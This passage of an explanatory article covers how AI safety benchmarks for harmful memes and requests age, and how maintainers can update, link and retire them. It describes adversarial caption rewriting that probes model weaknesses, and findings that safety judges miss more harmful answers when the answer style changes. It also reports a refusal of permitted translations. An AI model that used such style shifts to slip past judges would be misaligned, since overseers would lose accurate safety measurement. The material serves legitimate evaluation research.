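
*AdamMeme* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that tests how well models explain why a meme is harmful. GPT-4o performs every task in the system except answering the test questions.

The system started with six categories of harm: race, gender, religion, nationality, disability and animals. Three copies of GPT-4o sorted each meme into categories by majority vote, and they could propose a new category if none fit. Two further checks tested whether the harm was really in the meme and whether the new category overlapped with the old ones. The system added two categories from 5,000 memes, politics and child exploitation. GPT-4o then wrote a sentence for each meme stating the false belief behind it.

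Three copies of GPT-4o each explain the meme, and a fourth picks the best explanation or writes a better one to use as the reference. The model being tested then explains the same meme, and GPT-4o scores its explanation against the reference from 1 to 10. A score below 4 counts as a failure.

The system then looks for weaknesses in the model being tested. It takes a meme, finds three others that express a similar false belief, and uses the model's scores on them to write a caption that should be harder for that model. The picture stays the same, and the new caption must express the same belief. If the model's score falls, the system repeats the process with another similar meme, up to ten times; otherwise it stops.

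Across 11 models, the average failure rate ranged from 2.2% for GPT-4o to 54.1% for Qwen-VL-Chat. Leaving out the rewritten memes lowered these rates by only 1.5 to 4.7 points, partly because there were few of them. The nationality category had about 33, judging from the published percentages. GPT-4o failed on 0.5% of the 200 original memes in that category, which is one meme. With the rewrites included, its failure rate was 0.43%, which fits one failure in about 233 memes.

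The same arithmetic for all eight categories suggests about 300 rewrites alongside 1,577 originals. GPT-4o failed on roughly 10% of the rewrites, compared with 0.7% of the originals. The rewrites were clearly harder, but the overall failure rate of 2.2% depends on how many of them the system produced. With equal numbers of originals and rewrites, it would have been about 5%.

The system writes new captions, but they express the same beliefs as the old ones. All the memes came from three datasets dated 2020 to 2022, so the two "new" categories had been in the data for years before they were added to the list. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets don't fully represent the memes in circulation, and they plan to add newer ones. The system could process new memes if someone collected them.

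### New versions of existing items

*SDEval*, a paper by Wang, Tian and colleagues from the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, describes a system that varies the items of existing benchmarks. Each item is a picture with a question or instruction. The system can reword the text, edit the picture, have an image generator redraw it from a description, or combine these changes. A model then checks that the item still has the same meaning. If a redrawn picture has lost the essential content, the system tries again.

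The researchers compared 15 kinds of change and used two of the most effective for their main tests. On the MLLMGuard benchmark, the share of fully safe and responsible answers fell for all 17 models, by 3 to 18 percentage points. GPT-4o's share fell from 40.4% to 24.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.4% to 51.9%.

On a second benchmark, VLSBench, the rate of safe answers also fell for every model, but some models did not simply become less cautious. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused more often (18.8%, up from 11.8%) but gave fewer warnings (25.4%, down from 35.5%). Part of the VLSBench table looks like a copying error, because the same three figures appear as the original results of two models and as the results of a third after the changes.

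Wang and colleagues infer from the lower scores that models may have memorised safe answers to the original items, and that their system reduces the effect of contamination. The lower scores don't show either, because the new items may be harder. The researchers chose the changes because they had a large effect on safety scores, so a drop was likely even for a model that had never been trained on the benchmark.

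Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, tested this kind of claim properly. They chose ten models that showed no sign of having trained on five well-known benchmarks, then deliberately trained copies of them on the benchmark items. This gave them a clean and a contaminated version of each model. They updated the benchmarks in 20 different ways, such as rewording or translating the questions, and compared the results question by question with two measures:

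fidelity = 1 − share of questions on which the update changes the clean model's result

resistance = 1 − share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models' results differ

These measures detect changes that don't show up in an overall score. Suppose a clean model gets 70 of 100 questions right both before and after an update, but 15 answers have gone from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right. The score is the same, but fidelity is only 0.70, so the update may have changed what the questions test.

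None of the 20 methods had significantly better resistance across all five benchmarks than leaving the questions unchanged, and none did well on both measures. The benchmarks covered subjects such as science and mathematics, and the models had at most 34 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to safety tests with pictures. Still, it shows that a drop in scores isn't enough evidence that an update has dealt with contamination.

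A maintainer can estimate the effect of memorisation by writing some new items in the old formats, keeping them unpublished, and applying the same changes to them as to the published items. No model can have memorised the new items, so any drop in scores on them comes from the changes making them harder. If scores on the published items drop further, the extra drop is a rough estimate of the effect of memorisation.

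### What each system renews

| System | Harm categories | Wording | Images | Narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-BENCH Live | Yes, from new regulation | Yes | None, because it is text only | Only if they lead to a new category |
| AdamMeme | Yes, but from the memes supplied | Captions only | No | No |
| SDEval | No | Yes | Yes, edited or redrawn | No |

AdamMeme and SDEval are designed to preserve the meaning of each item, so the new version can keep the old label. This saves labeling work, but it also means they can't add a new narrative, which has no old label to reuse. If 40% of current harmful content has no counterpart in a benchmark, rewriting every item ten times leaves that share at 40%.

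Both systems still have other uses. Varying an item shows whether a model's safe answer depends on exact wording, and rewriting captions shows developers which kinds of meme their model explains badly.

### Difficult items and representative items

A test made of difficult items can reveal a model's weaknesses, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on both difficult and representative conversations. The difficult ones were conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of those involving harassment. For the representative test, OpenAI took a broad sample of recent conversations with GPT-5.4 Thinking, had GPT-5.5 write the last reply in each, and labelled the replies automatically. It estimated that about 0.056% of the replies would potentially violate its harassment policy.

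Much of the gap between 17.8% and 0.056% exists because most ordinary conversations have nothing to do with harassment. The 0.056% figure is also uncertain, since OpenAI describes the method behind it as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. Even so, taking 17.8% as the chance of a bad reply in ordinary use would overstate it by a factor of hundreds.

Choosing items because a model fails on them also makes comparisons between models unfair. Suppose models A and B each fail on 50 of 1,000 representative posts, with 20 failures in common. A test made of A's 50 failures gives A a score of 0% and B a score of 60%, although the two models are equally good. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) concludes that absolute scores on such tests are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging,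 but May Not Be Fair*, found that items collected to fool one model lowered every model's score, but lowered that model's disproportionately.

The objection applies most strongly to AdamMeme, which writes different captions for each model, so two models' failure rates come from partly different tests. SDEval applies the same kinds of change to every model, but the researchers chose those changes for their effect on scores. The objection is weakest for AIR-BENCH Live, because its critic judges whether a draft is clear, concrete and natural, and the system doesn't select drafts by whether a model fails on them.

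Difficult items are useful when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.056%, a random sample contains about one failure in every 1,800 replies, so comparing two models would take a very large sample. Difficult items can also be realistic, because users adapt to moderation. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that moderation systems did much worse when the test content adapted to their decisions. A maintainer should therefore keep difficult items in a separate set with its own score, and use a representative sample to estimate how often a model fails.

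Test items generated to be harder may not stay hard for long. Anthropic introduced harder, synthetically altered versions of its standard test requests with Claude Opus 4.6. It had dropped them by the time it tested Claude Opus 4.8, because recent models scored at or near the maximum and the altered requests added little beyond the smaller original sets. Its policy experts now keep the standard sets current by following new threats and real usage. Most outside maintainers can't fully copy this approach because they don't have access to users' requests.

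Difficult sets also need checking for items that shouldn't count as failures. On OpenAI's difficult set, the score for hate fell from 94.3% with GPT-5.4 Thinking to 86.8% with GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, although its policies permit such translations.

### Generators and judges with outdated knowledge

A model can't write about a meme format it has never encountered unless someone explains it. *AVMeme Exam* (2026) tested models on audio and video memes and found that they were most accurate on memes from 1980 to 2000 and less accurate on memes from after 2020. The researchers suggest this is because recent memes appear less often in training data, though they could also be harder for other reasons.

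AdamMeme discards any meme that GPT-4o votes harmless, so GPT-4o's outdated knowledge can keep new memes out of the test. GPT-4o's training data predates the Agartha memes of 2025, so the model would probably vote many of them harmless. If one did get through, GPT-4o's reference explanation would probably miss the allusion, and a tested model that explained the allusion correctly could lose points.

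A model's stated cutoff date doesn't reliably show how recent its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models have more than one partial cutoff, and that a model may give a cutoff date that is too early while also inventing events from long after its training. Models can also rely on outdated information without showing any uncertainty. A safer test is to ask the model to explain a few dozen recent memes whose dates and meanings are known. If its explanations get worse for memes that appeared after a certain month, people need to supply the background for anything newer.

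Judge models can also become less accurate when the answers they score change, even if the harmful content stays the same. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that judges trained on answers from older models were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on newer answers helped considerably, with little loss of accuracy on older ones.

Safety judges are sensitive to style as well. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different answer style raised the share of harmful answers that judges missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that accuracy also depends heavily on which model wrote the answers. For one type of request, the same judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's answers to 58% on another's, where guessing would score 50%.

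Such errors can make a model look safer than it is. The harmful response rate that a judge reports depends on the true rate and on two kinds of mistake:

reported rate = true rate × (1 − share of harmful answers missed) + (1 − true rate) × share of harmless answers flagged

Suppose 20% of an old model's answers are harmful, and the judge misses 10% of the harmful ones and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The reported rate of harmful answers is 19.6%. A new model gives as many harmful answers, but in a style that makes the judge miss 34% of them. Its reported rate is 14.8%, so it appears almost 5 percentage points safer.

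A maintainer can correct this by labelling a sample of each model's answers by hand, measuring both kinds of mistake, and solving for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − share of harmless flagged) / (1 − share of harmful missed − share of harmless flagged)

For the new model, this gives (14.8 − 2) / (1 − 0.34 − 0.02) = 20%. The precision of the correction depends on the sample. If the sample contains 50 harmful answers, the share missed could be from about 21% to 47%, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 25%.

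Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4o's scores with those of human experts on more than 600 explanations. The average scores were almost identical (6.20 and 6.18), but GPT-4o counted 24% of the explanations as failures and the experts counted 20%. This four-point difference is about as large as the biggest effects of rewriting the captions, so the failure rates are approximate.

Changing a judge's instructions may not be enough to update it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) tested 13 judges in five languages and found that they mostly applied their own standard of what is unsafe, even when instructed to apply a different policy. Explaining a new code word may work better than changing a rule, because it adds a fact without contradicting the judge's standard of harm, but a maintainer should test this on labelled examples. AIR-BENCH Live added judging instructions for its 21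 new categories and left those for the 314 old ones unchanged.

Replacing the judge is often simpler. Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge for its tests of harmful requests. The old judge tended to give extreme scores and may have rated some moderate violations as harmless. The change also altered the scores of earlier models, which is a reason to save every model's answers so that a new judge can rescore them.

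### How much human review is realistic

Human review catches many of these errors but slows updates. Sun and colleagues point out that if an update changes the questions so much that people have to check them, the method is no longer fully automatic. How much review slows an update depends on the system. AIR-BENCH Live drafts eight requests per category, so a reviewer who checks all 335 categories has to read 2,680 drafts, which takes about 22 hours at 30 seconds each. Checking only the 21 new categories means reading 168 drafts. That takes less than an hour and a half, plus time for the translations, so there is little reason to skip the review.

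Review takes more work for AdamMeme because each model gets its own captions. If each model has about 300 rewrites and each rewrite takes a minute to check, reviewing the captions for 11 models would take about 55 hours, and little of that work can be reused for the next model.

Reviewers' time is better spent on items based on new material. After a team finds a new format, it can choose a few examples with known dates, write down what they mean, and label them. A model can then write variations, translations, and instructions for a refusal test, and reviewers can check a sample. A system like AIR-BENCH Live could search reports from groups that monitor online hate as well as new laws, provided it wrote new requests when a report matched an existing category. None of the three systems works this way yet.

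Generated variations of one post, like memes in the same format, aren't independent evidence. The maintainer should therefore calculate the margin of error from the number of original posts, and give each original post the same weight however many versions of it the benchmark contains.

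## Keeping scores comparable when the items change

Adding this year's memes to a benchmark makes it more relevant, but the new scores cannot be compared directly with earlier ones. If one model scored 92% two years ago and another scores 88% today, the newer model may be less safe, or the new items may be harder. If the items stay the same, scores remain comparable but measure how models handle content that fewer and fewer people post.

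AI researchers have often replaced worn-out benchmarks with new ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, points out that the replacements have different goals and "cannot be placed on one timeless difficulty scale". A maintainer can do better by planning for comparison before the first update, since some of the necessary data cannot be collected later.

### Numbered and dated releases

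At a minimum, maintainers should leave a benchmark release unchanged once it is public. They should give any change to the items, labels or scoring rule a new release number and date, and keep the old release available for checking. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on computer tasks, has a file for each release that lists the exact versions of the tasks, code, websites and operating system. Its maintainers make corrections in a new release, leave the old file unchanged, and advise comparing scores only within a release.

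Some updates leave old scores comparable, so the release notes should say which ones do. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of models' knowledge of Australian clinical policy, has a good example:

| Release | Change | Comparable with the release before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.2 (September 2026) | 15 more models, 11 items repaired or converted to forced choice | No |
| 1.3 and 1.4 (October 2026) | Three more models, same items | Yes |
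| 1.4.1 (23 October 2026) | One answer key corrected to match the current guideline | Yes, except on the corrected item |

A benchmark with outdated labels needs the same kind of correction as the one in release 1.4.1. The maintainers had stored the models' replies, so they could rescore the item without rerunning any models.

Readers can use release numbers to see which scores they shouldn't compare, but the numbers don't make those scores comparable. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence on AI progress, concludes that tracking change over time requires linking the releases explicitly.

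### Running older models on the new release

The most reliable way to link scores across versions is to run older models on the new items. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) did this after correcting a 2024 benchmark of office tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one. If a newer model had also scored 57% on the corrected version, comparing that score with GPT-4's old one would have falsely suggested an 8-point improvement.

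Older models don't stay available forever. During the *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) study, the provider marked Claude Sonnet 4 as "legacy" and its service began refusing requests, so the researchers never got its scores for their English essays. A maintainer should therefore run every available model on each new benchmark release as soon as it is ready. It also helps to include several open models and keep copies of their weights, because no company can withdraw those copies.

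### From AIR-BENCH 2024 to AIR-BENCH Live

It would be much cheaper to run a few models on both releases, work out the average change, and apply it to everyone else's old scores. AIR-BENCH Live shows why this can fail. The update rewrote every old request, so the two releases have no items in common, but *AIR-BENCH Live* reports results for the same 14 models on both, in English and with the same judge. The average score fell by 0.06, on a scale where 1 means that the model refused everything. Individual changes ranged from −0.20 to +0.03. These are seven of the models:

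| Model | 2024 requests | New requests | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | −19 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | −9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.69 | 0.49 | −20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.63 | −5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.65 | −2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.64 | +3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.59 | 0.45 | −14 |

Kimi K2 led Llama 3.3 70B by 20 points on the old requests and trailed it by 2 on the new ones. With 670 new requests, each score has a margin of error of up to 4 points, so the two models are effectively tied on the new requests. The loss of a 20-point lead is much too large to be due to chance.

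No single correction can convert the old scores into the new ones. Four models in the table scored between 0.67 and 0.70 on the old requests, but between 0.49 and 0.65 on the new ones. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 dropped from 0.69 to 0.49, while Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 0.68 to 0.63.

Suppose a successor to DeepSeek V3.2 scores 0.60 on the new requests. Subtracting the average change from V3.2's old score estimates its score on the new requests at 0.63, so the successor looks slightly less safe. V3.2's actual score on them is 0.49, so the successor is 11 points safer.

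The 21 new categories explain little of this. They account for about 6% of the new requests, so complying with every request in them would have lowered Kimi K2's score by only 5 points. Most of its drop must come from the rewriting of the old categories. The old scores don't support the claim in *AIR-BENCH Live* that the largest drops were concentrated among the more compliant models. Among the 12 models without a filter that blocked everything, Kimi K2 had the second safest old score, and old scores had almost no correlation with the change (0.07). Some models may have been trained on the old public requests, or the new wording may be harder for some models than for others. The comparison can't separate these explanations.

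Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, propose a sensible rule for agent benchmarks. The maintainer runs the same models on both releases and presents the releases as one linked series only if the models' scores change by roughly the same amount and their ranking stays the same. Otherwise, the maintainer treats them as separate tests. The AIR-BENCH releases meet neither condition. The score changes for the 12 models have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, whereas sampling error alone would produce less than 3 if the old sample was about as large as the new one. The rank correlation between the releases is 0.69.

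Other updates change model rankings less. *MMBench-Live* (2026), an update of a benchmark for models that process images, largely preserved the models' overall ranking, though rankings on individual skills matched the original less closely.

If two releases don't link, the maintainer can still keep the older items and publish a separate score for each collection period. Here is a hypothetical result:

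| Items collected in | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 95% | 94% |
| 2025 | 93% | 94% |
| 2026 | 82% | 91% |

The overall averages, 90% and 93%, would not show that Model A's weakness is in recent content. Readers can also compare a 2027 model with either model on the 2024 items alone. The drawback is that each period needs enough items for its own score, about 1,400 to detect a 5-point change.

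### Linking scores as exam boards do

Exam boards have dealt with this problem for about a century, because they can't give every year's students the same questions. They use equating, which adjusts scores for unintended differences in difficulty between editions of a test. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010), in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating*, call it essential for any programme that keeps producing new editions and expects the scores to keep their meaning.

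Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes the main methods. The simplest one that allows for a difference in spread matches the average and standard deviation of the two tests:

equivalent new score = new average + (new standard deviation ÷ old standard deviation) × (old score − old average)

For the 12 unfiltered AIR-BENCH models, the average fell from 0.667 to 0.596 and the standard deviation rose from 0.147 to 0.170. Kimi K2's old score of 0.81 therefore converts to 0.596 + (0.170 ÷ 0.147) × 0.143 = 0.76, which is 14 points above its real score. The formula also overestimates DeepSeek V3.2's score by 13 points and underestimates Llama 3.3 70B's by 11 points.

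The method fails here because it does not meet two of the requirements that Moses lists. Both editions must measure the same thing, but AIR-BENCH Live added new kinds of harm. The conversion must also be the same whichever group of test takers it is based on. Scores fell by an average of 17 points for the two DeepSeek models and 3.5 points for the two Gemini models, so a conversion based on one company's models would be wrong for the other's.

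For tests that differ in content, Moses reports a rule of thumb that a conversion table needs a correlation of at least 0.866 between the two sets of scores. At that level, knowing the old score removes half of the uncertainty about the new one. The correlation across the 12 models is 0.90, which meets that threshold, but it depends on Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored highest on both releases, and Mistral Large, which scored lowest on both. Among the other ten models the correlation is 0.50, so knowing the old score removes only 13% of the uncertainty. Dropping the extremes lowers almost any correlation, but a conversion that can't distinguish between the ten models in the middle is little use in practice.

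AI researchers have begun to use a more ambitious method, item response theory, which places test takers and tests on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied a version of it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and the predicted score follows an S-shaped curve σ:

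score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

With a slope of 1, a model with a capability of 2 scores 50% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and 88% on one with a difficulty of 0. Models tested on several benchmarks link them, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same one. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) links different years in the same way, using models such as GPT-4o, which was released in May 2024 and has scores on 17 benchmarks from 2024 to 2026.

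The method assumes that one number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues treat this as a simplification, and found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. The assumption looks even weaker for safety. On AIR-BENCH Live, Kimi K2 and Llama 3 8B have similar overall scores (0.58 and 0.53), but Llama 3 8B scored much higher on requests about monetised sexual content (0.75 against 0.00), and Kimi K2 scored much higher on requests to discourage people from taking part in democracy (0.78 against 0.22). Each of these category scores seems to come from only 16 answers, but the gaps are large, and no single safety number could predict both.

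A statistical link is therefore easiest to defend within one harm category. According to the National Academies' *Uncommon Measures* (1999), a report on linking educational tests, the method also needs many items and a large, representative group of test takers. Fourteen models are too few to meet the second requirement.

### Anchor items

Anchor items stay the same from one release to the next. They are most useful when an older model is no longer available, because its stored answers to those items can still be compared with a newer model's answers.

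Suppose a withdrawn model scored 80% on the 2025 release, and a newer model scores 76% on the 2026 release. The releases share 400 anchor items, on which the old model scored 78% and the new one scores 85%. This is a 7-point improvement, with a margin of error of about 5 points, so the newer model's lower overall score probably reflects harder new items.

Moses recommends that anchor items match the whole test in content and average difficulty, and repeats a long-standing guideline of at least 20 items or 20% of the test. The 20-item minimum is too low for benchmarks, which need several hundred anchors, because someone comparing two models can average only over items, while an exam board can also average over thousands of students.

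Anchors have two weaknesses that get worse with time. They age, so a comparison based on them covers only old content. The anchors will overstate the progress of a model that has improved on old hoaxes but not on new code words. Anchors also leak into training data. Suppose the new items are as hard as the old ones, but a model scores 80% on unseen items and 90% on anchors it has memorised. The maintainer would wrongly conclude that the new items are 10 points harder and raise the model's score to compensate.

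For both reasons, a maintainer should keep the anchors unpublished and replace some of them in each release. The maintainer should immediately remove any anchor whose label has changed, and check for contamination if an anchor suddenly becomes much easier than the others.

### Changing the judge model

A comparison between releases is fair only if the same judge model scored both. But over the years, a judge's provider may withdraw it, and even an open model's knowledge becomes outdated.

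A newer judge model may not be more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested four successive MiniMax models as judges on the same sets of answers and found no significant difference in accuracy between any two consecutive models.

It can also be much worse. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same machine learning research proposals. They distinguish three outcomes, each with its own remedy:

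- All the scores move up or down but the order stays the same, so a simple conversion is enough. The change from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 was mostly of this kind, with scores rising by about 0.3 standard deviations.
- The order changes, so the new judge has to score the old material again.
- The judge stops distinguishing between good and bad, so nobody should use it. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific justification for each one.

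Zhang and Yang estimate that about 200 test judgements are enough to tell which case applies. The test material should include ordinary examples as well as clear-cut ones. In their study, the newer Gemma model looked much stricter than the older one on a set that included deliberately clean and flawed proposals, but the difference was about a third as large on ordinary proposals.

Scores on a safety benchmark with stored answers rarely need to be converted, because the new judge can score all those answers again. For AIR-BENCH Live, this would mean 14 × 2,680 = 37,520 judgements.

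### A price index for safety

Anchors and reruns connect one release to the next, but a benchmark with yearly updates also needs a series that lasts longer. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, the cybersecurity paper that compares benchmarks to a consumer price index with a changing basket, suggests a compromise in which a stable set of tasks serves for long-run comparison and a live set covers current threats. Its researchers wanted to avoid repeating the history of intrusion detection, a field that used datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade although they were obsolete within two years.

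The paper doesn't work out how to connect one basket with the next, but statistical agencies have a standard method called chaining. They price both baskets in an overlap period, calculate each change within a single basket, and multiply the changes together. A benchmark could do the same with the failure rate of the leading model:

| | 2025 model | 2026 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on release 1 | 20% | 15% | – |
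| Failure rate on release 2 | – | 24% | 18% |
| Chained index | 100 | 75 | 56 |

The 2026 model took both releases, so it provides the overlap. The failure rate fell by a quarter on release 1 and by another quarter on release 2, so the index is about 56 (100 × 0.75 × 0.75). A reader who compared the raw rates of 20% and 18% would see almost no progress. The index doesn't show that the 2027 model would fail on 11% of release 1, because nobody has tested that.

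The result can depend heavily on which model provides the overlap. Suppose a new model scores 0.70 on AIR-BENCH Live, which leaves a gap of 0.30 to a perfect score. Kimi K2's gap doubled between the releases, from 0.19 to 0.38, so chaining through Kimi K2 halves the new model's gap and gives it 0.85 on the old scale. Chaining through Llama 3.3 70B, whose gap shrank from 0.39 to 0.36, gives 0.68. Using the average gap of all 12 unfiltered models gives 0.75, which is more stable but still wrong for many models. Chaining is therefore better for tracking a trend across many models than for comparing two.

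Errors also accumulate across links. If each link has an independent margin of error of 3 points, a chain of four has a margin of 6. Exam boards reduce this error by linking each new test to several old ones. Moses reports that from 1994 to 2016, each new edition of the SAT, a US university admissions test, was linked to four earlier ones. A benchmark maintainer could likewise run the overlap models on the last three or four releases.

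Safety benchmarks differ from price indexes in other ways too. A model can do better on an item because the item was public, whereas adding bread to a price index doesn't make bread cheaper. Shoppers also tend to buy less of a product when its price rises, while people evading moderation post more of whatever gets through, so last year's weights may understate this year's failures.

The hardest problem is that different harms have no agreed weights. A price index can weight goods by what households spend on them, but a hateful meme and advice on self-harm have no common unit. Suppose a model's failure rate falls from 10% to 6% on hate and rises from 4% to 6% on self-harm. With equal weights, the overall rate falls from 7% to 6%. If self-harm counts three times as much as hate, the overall rate rises from 5.5% to 6%. The maintainer should publish the weights and the rate for each category,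 so that readers who disagree with the weights can calculate their own index.

### Public and hidden items

Hidden items protect a benchmark from contamination, but outsiders can't check whether they are current or correctly labelled. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the AI benchmarking organisation MLCommons, tries to balance secrecy with outside access. MLCommons divided the benchmark's 24,000 prompts at random into equal practice and official sets. Anyone can download a tenth of the practice set, and developers can request the rest. The official set stays confidential, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve to rotate into it.

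Because both sets come from the same pool, a model that hasn't trained on either should score about the same on both. If a model gives safe answers to 95% of prompts, a difference of more than about 0.6 points between the sets is unlikely to be due to chance, so the comparison would detect even slight overfitting.

MLCommons also keeps its judge models secret, since a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without a perfectly safe model. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from rescoring old answers. The test prompts aren't completely secret, because a company can log them when a maintainer tests a model through its service.

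A maintainer who keeps test items hidden can reduce the loss of transparency by publishing each item's date, category and meme format. Outsiders could then estimate coverage and see how old the items are. The maintainer can also publish items once they leave the official set, so that others can check the labels.

AILuminate's grades are also hard to compare over time, because all except the top grade depend on how a model's rate of unsafe answers compares with a reference rate from the two best small open models. A model that gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts is graded "Good" if the reference rate is also 2%. If better open models later lower the reference rate to 0.6%, the same answers are graded "Poor", because the model's rate is now more than three times the reference. MLCommons expects the reference to improve and wants the standard to rise with it. The percentage of unsafe answers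 is therefore a better measure than the grade for tracking a model over several years.

### What to report with a score

A score is hard to interpret later without details that take only a few lines to record. Zhu and colleagues recommend stating the versions of the benchmark and the scoring system, the scoring rules, the uncertainty and any known limits on comparison. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting malicious add-ons for AI agents, has a similar list. For a safety benchmark whose content ages, a report should include at least:

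| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Release number and date | Shows which other scores are comparable |
| Collection dates of the items, including the newest and the median | Shows which recent content the benchmark can't contain |
| Exact model version, test date and any filter | Separates changes in the model from changes in the service |
| Judge model, its version and its instructions | Allows someone to repeat or replace the scoring |
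| Number of items, margin of error and category weights | Shows which differences could be chance and what the average represents |
| Results of older models on the same release | Gives the only direct comparison over time |

The report should also include the number of answers the judge failed to score and how they were counted. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, the software recorded an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A. It didn't log these cases, so the researchers couldn't tell how much they affected the results.

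A complete statement can still be short: "Model X, version of 3 March 2027, tested on 10 March without a filter, answered 87% of 1,400 items safely (margin of error 2 points) on release 2027.1. The items date from July to December 2026 and count equally. Judge Y, version 2, scored all the answers with the instructions published in that release. Model W, which scored 91% on release 2026.1, scored 84% on this release with the same judge." Readers can see that Model X is probably safer than Model W on current content, even though Model W scored higher a year earlier.

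## Retiring a benchmark and paying for its upkeep

Publishing a new release doesn't stop people from using the old one. Researchers can still download it, and a company can go on quoting an old score that makes its model look safe. A maintainer who wants to prevent this can announce a deprecation, a public notice that nobody should use a benchmark, or part of it, to evaluate models any more. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) sets out when and how to do this.

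### Seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven problems that can justify a deprecation:

- Saturation.
- Contamination.
- Statistical bias, when an unbalanced mix of items lets a model score well without the skill. If 95% of the memes in a test are harmless, a model that calls everything harmless is right 95% of the time.
- Annotation errors. Researchers who checked MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge, found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed.
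- Task obsolescence, when the task no longer matters or models have effectively solved it. Unscrambling letters is an example for models built to reason.
- Invalidated assumptions, when a simplification no longer fits real use. One common test asks a model to find a single fact in a long text, while many applications need several facts and some reasoning about them.
- Semantic drift, which is another name for concept shift.

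San Joaquin and colleagues don't list missing content as a separate reason to retire a benchmark, though they mention under semantic drift that benchmarks can become unrepresentative as language and conventions change. A benchmark could lack every meme format of the past two years and still have unseen, difficult and correctly labelled items. Relabelling, the usual remedy for semantic drift, doesn't add missing content, so a maintainer should treat low coverage as an eighth reason.

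A maintainer can deprecate a benchmark fully or partially. Partial deprecation means repairing or removing the faulty items and keeping the rest in use. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest it for contamination and statistical bias, because a maintainer can remove leaked items or rebalance the mix. They think an obsolete task or an invalidated assumption typically calls for full deprecation, and the right response to annotation errors depends on how many there are. They don't say which suits semantic drift. Partial deprecation will often be enough, since a change in meaning may affect only the items that share a word or image.

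### Assessing a five-year-old meme benchmark

Imagine that a university team published a recognition test in late 2021 with 10,000 memes, half of them hateful. The team put 8,000 memes online and kept 2,000, chosen at random, hidden. It has changed nothing since. In the assessment phase of the framework, the team checks the benchmark for each problem, reads published criticism, and asks for feedback from people who use the benchmark or helped to build it. It might find the following:

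| Problem | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Leading models recognise about 97% of the public hateful memes | Stop comparing leading models on them |
| Contamination | The same models recognise only 88% of the hidden ones | Withdraw all 8,000 public memes from scoring |
| Statistical bias | Half of the hateful memes attack one religion, compared with a fifth of those in a recent random sample | Keep them but give them less weight |
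| Annotation errors | 60 of the 2,000 hidden memes had the wrong label from the start | Relabel |
| Semantic drift | 40 hidden memes have changed meaning, and nobody can judge another 30 without knowing who posted them | Relabel the 40 and withdraw the 30 |
| Task obsolescence | Platforms still need to recognise hateful memes | Keep the task |
| Invalidated assumptions | The team assumed that memes are still images, but a third of recent hateful ones are videos | Limit the claim to still images |
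| Low coverage | 60 of 200 recent hateful still images have no counterpart | Collect new memes |

The public and hidden memes came from the same pool, so memorisation most likely caused the 9-point gap between their scores. The hidden memes' 88% is therefore the better estimate for old content. The benchmark doesn't cover 30% of current content. The covered part contributes 0.7 × 88 = 61.6 points to the true recognition rate, and the uncovered part contributes between 0 and 30. The true rate is between about 62% and 92%, so the published 97% is too high even if the models recognise every new meme.

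The team should choose partial deprecation, keeping 1,870 of the 2,000 hidden memes unchanged, relabeling 100 and withdrawing 30. The remaining 1,970 become the 2021 group in a new release, alongside recently collected memes. The 8,000 public memes stay in an archive, where researchers can use them for practice or to study how memes have changed. Checking the labels would take 100 hours in total if three annotators each spent a minute on every hidden meme.

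If the team had kept no hidden memes, retiring the benchmark entirely would be the better choice. Correcting the labels of memorised items doesn't make the models forget them, and removing the leaked items would leave no memes to test with.

### Announcing the decision

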